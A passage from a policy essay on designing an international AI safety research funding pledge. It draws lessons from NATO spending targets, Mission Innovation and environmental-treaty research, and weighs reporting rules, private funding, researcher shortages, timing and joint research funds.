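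The new NATO pledge is also looser because up to 1.5 percent of GDP can go to broader security, such as protecting infrastructure and networks. ICDS notes that NATO's official figures do not cover this part. Reuters reported that most of the increase Italy planned for 2026 came from domestic security, such as police duties. An AI safety pledge with a large "wider security" category would invite governments to do the same.

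Reviewers could also look at results. ClearPath wanted Mission Innovation to track patents and falling technology costs as well as spending. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress comparable to the price of a solar panel, so reviewers would have to judge the research itself. That would take longer, and their conclusions would be easier to dispute.

If an AI safety group expelled members that fell short, as Atkinson proposed for Mission Innovation, it would no longer be able to track the budgets it most needed to watch. It could instead publish its own budget estimate for any member that failed to report.

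### Whether stricter terms lose members

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on how many joined. Provisions for financial or technical assistance raised participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes also helped.

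These results suggest that governments could have outsiders count the spending under an AI safety pledge without losing many signatories, while a precise spending target might put some off. Offering grants or computing power to poorer members could win some of them back. However, the evidence comes from binding treaties that governments succeeded in negotiating, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. A voluntary pledge is also easier to abandon. Governments can also avoid a target without leaving the group, as Spain did when it negotiated an exemption from NATO's 5 percent target.

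There is also a theoretical case for starting with weak terms. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds, in its model, that loose agreements (broad, shallow and short-lived) leave countries better off than tight ones (narrow, deep and long-lived). A coalition that starts small can also grow. For AI safety, this would favour a two- or three-year pledge with modest sums and good reporting, which members could strengthen when they renewed it. Mission Innovation's members instead weakened both its target and its reporting when they renewed it.

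### Where energy is a poor guide

**Most AI research is private.** Private investment in generative AI alone was $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. If 1 percent of that went to safety research, the $250 million would exceed all the public money for such research that outsiders can identify in a year. Doubling public budgets could therefore make little difference to the total.

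Public money can still pay for work that companies neglect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably underfunded because, much like research on solar cells, it has high upfront costs and its benefits spread to rivals. The paper describes public grants as essential, but also suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance, which could give insurers or the companies a reason to fund safety research jointly. Companies could also join a pledge by committing computing power, provided they stated an amount for each year, which OpenAI did not do.

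**Some safety work makes models more capable.** A better method for making a model follow instructions can speed up the development of systems that people cannot yet control, whereas a more efficient solar cell does not make climate change worse. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure computing power but find it harder to tell whether it is used for safety or capability research. Excluding everything with a capability benefit would rule out much useful safety research. NATO faces a similar problem with projects that are partly civilian, and it lets members count the military part only if they can identify or estimate it separately. A similar rule for AI would stop a ministry from counting a whole training project because one part of it tested safety, though officials would still have to estimate that part's share.

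**Trained researchers may be scarcer than money.** To use invented numbers again, 20 million pays for 100 researchers at 200,000 each. If nobody trains more, 40 million may mostly raise the pay of the same 100 people or draw researchers from other safety teams, so spending would double without doubling the research. A shortage of researchers was probably not yet the main limit on Britain's Alignment Project, which could have funded the rest of its shortlist for about £18 million at the same average grant. A much larger pledge could run short of people, so it would need to pay for training early and keep budgets level after the target year, which Congress failed to do for American medical research.

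**Five years is a long time in AI.** OpenAI created and disbanded its Superalignment team in less than a year. If a budget doubles over five years by growing by the same percentage each year, 64 percent of the extra money arrives in the last two years. Germany's largest new energy projects started more than four years after the Paris launch. A government that instead doubled its budget within two years and then held it level would add about 60 percent more money over the five years. But the faster schedule would worsen any shortage of researchers and leave less time to find good projects.

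### Joint projects instead of a headline number

Governments could avoid most of these disputes by paying fixed sums into a common research fund. A payment of £10 million needs no baseline, and outsiders can check whether it arrived and what it bought. This approach stayed marginal in energy, where joint calls provided roughly $90 million a year. But AI safety research is so small that the same sum would equal the low estimate of all the funding outsiders can identify for 2025–26.

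Joint research can also attract members. Bernauer and colleagues cite the economist Scott Barrett's argument that countries have more reason to join a treaty if outsiders cannot use the research it pays for. Withholding AI safety research would do more harm than good, because everyone gains if a careless developer elsewhere adopts a safer method. A fund could instead publish its findings and reserve grants and computing power for members.

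The main objection is that a government can pay into the fund by cutting its own grants. In the invented example, taking the contribution of 20 million from the alignment budget would leave total spending unchanged. Members would therefore still have to publish their national totals using a common definition, even if they promised no specific increase. They would also have to let the fund choose the best proposals from any member country, although Canada reserved its share of the Alignment Project for Canadian research.
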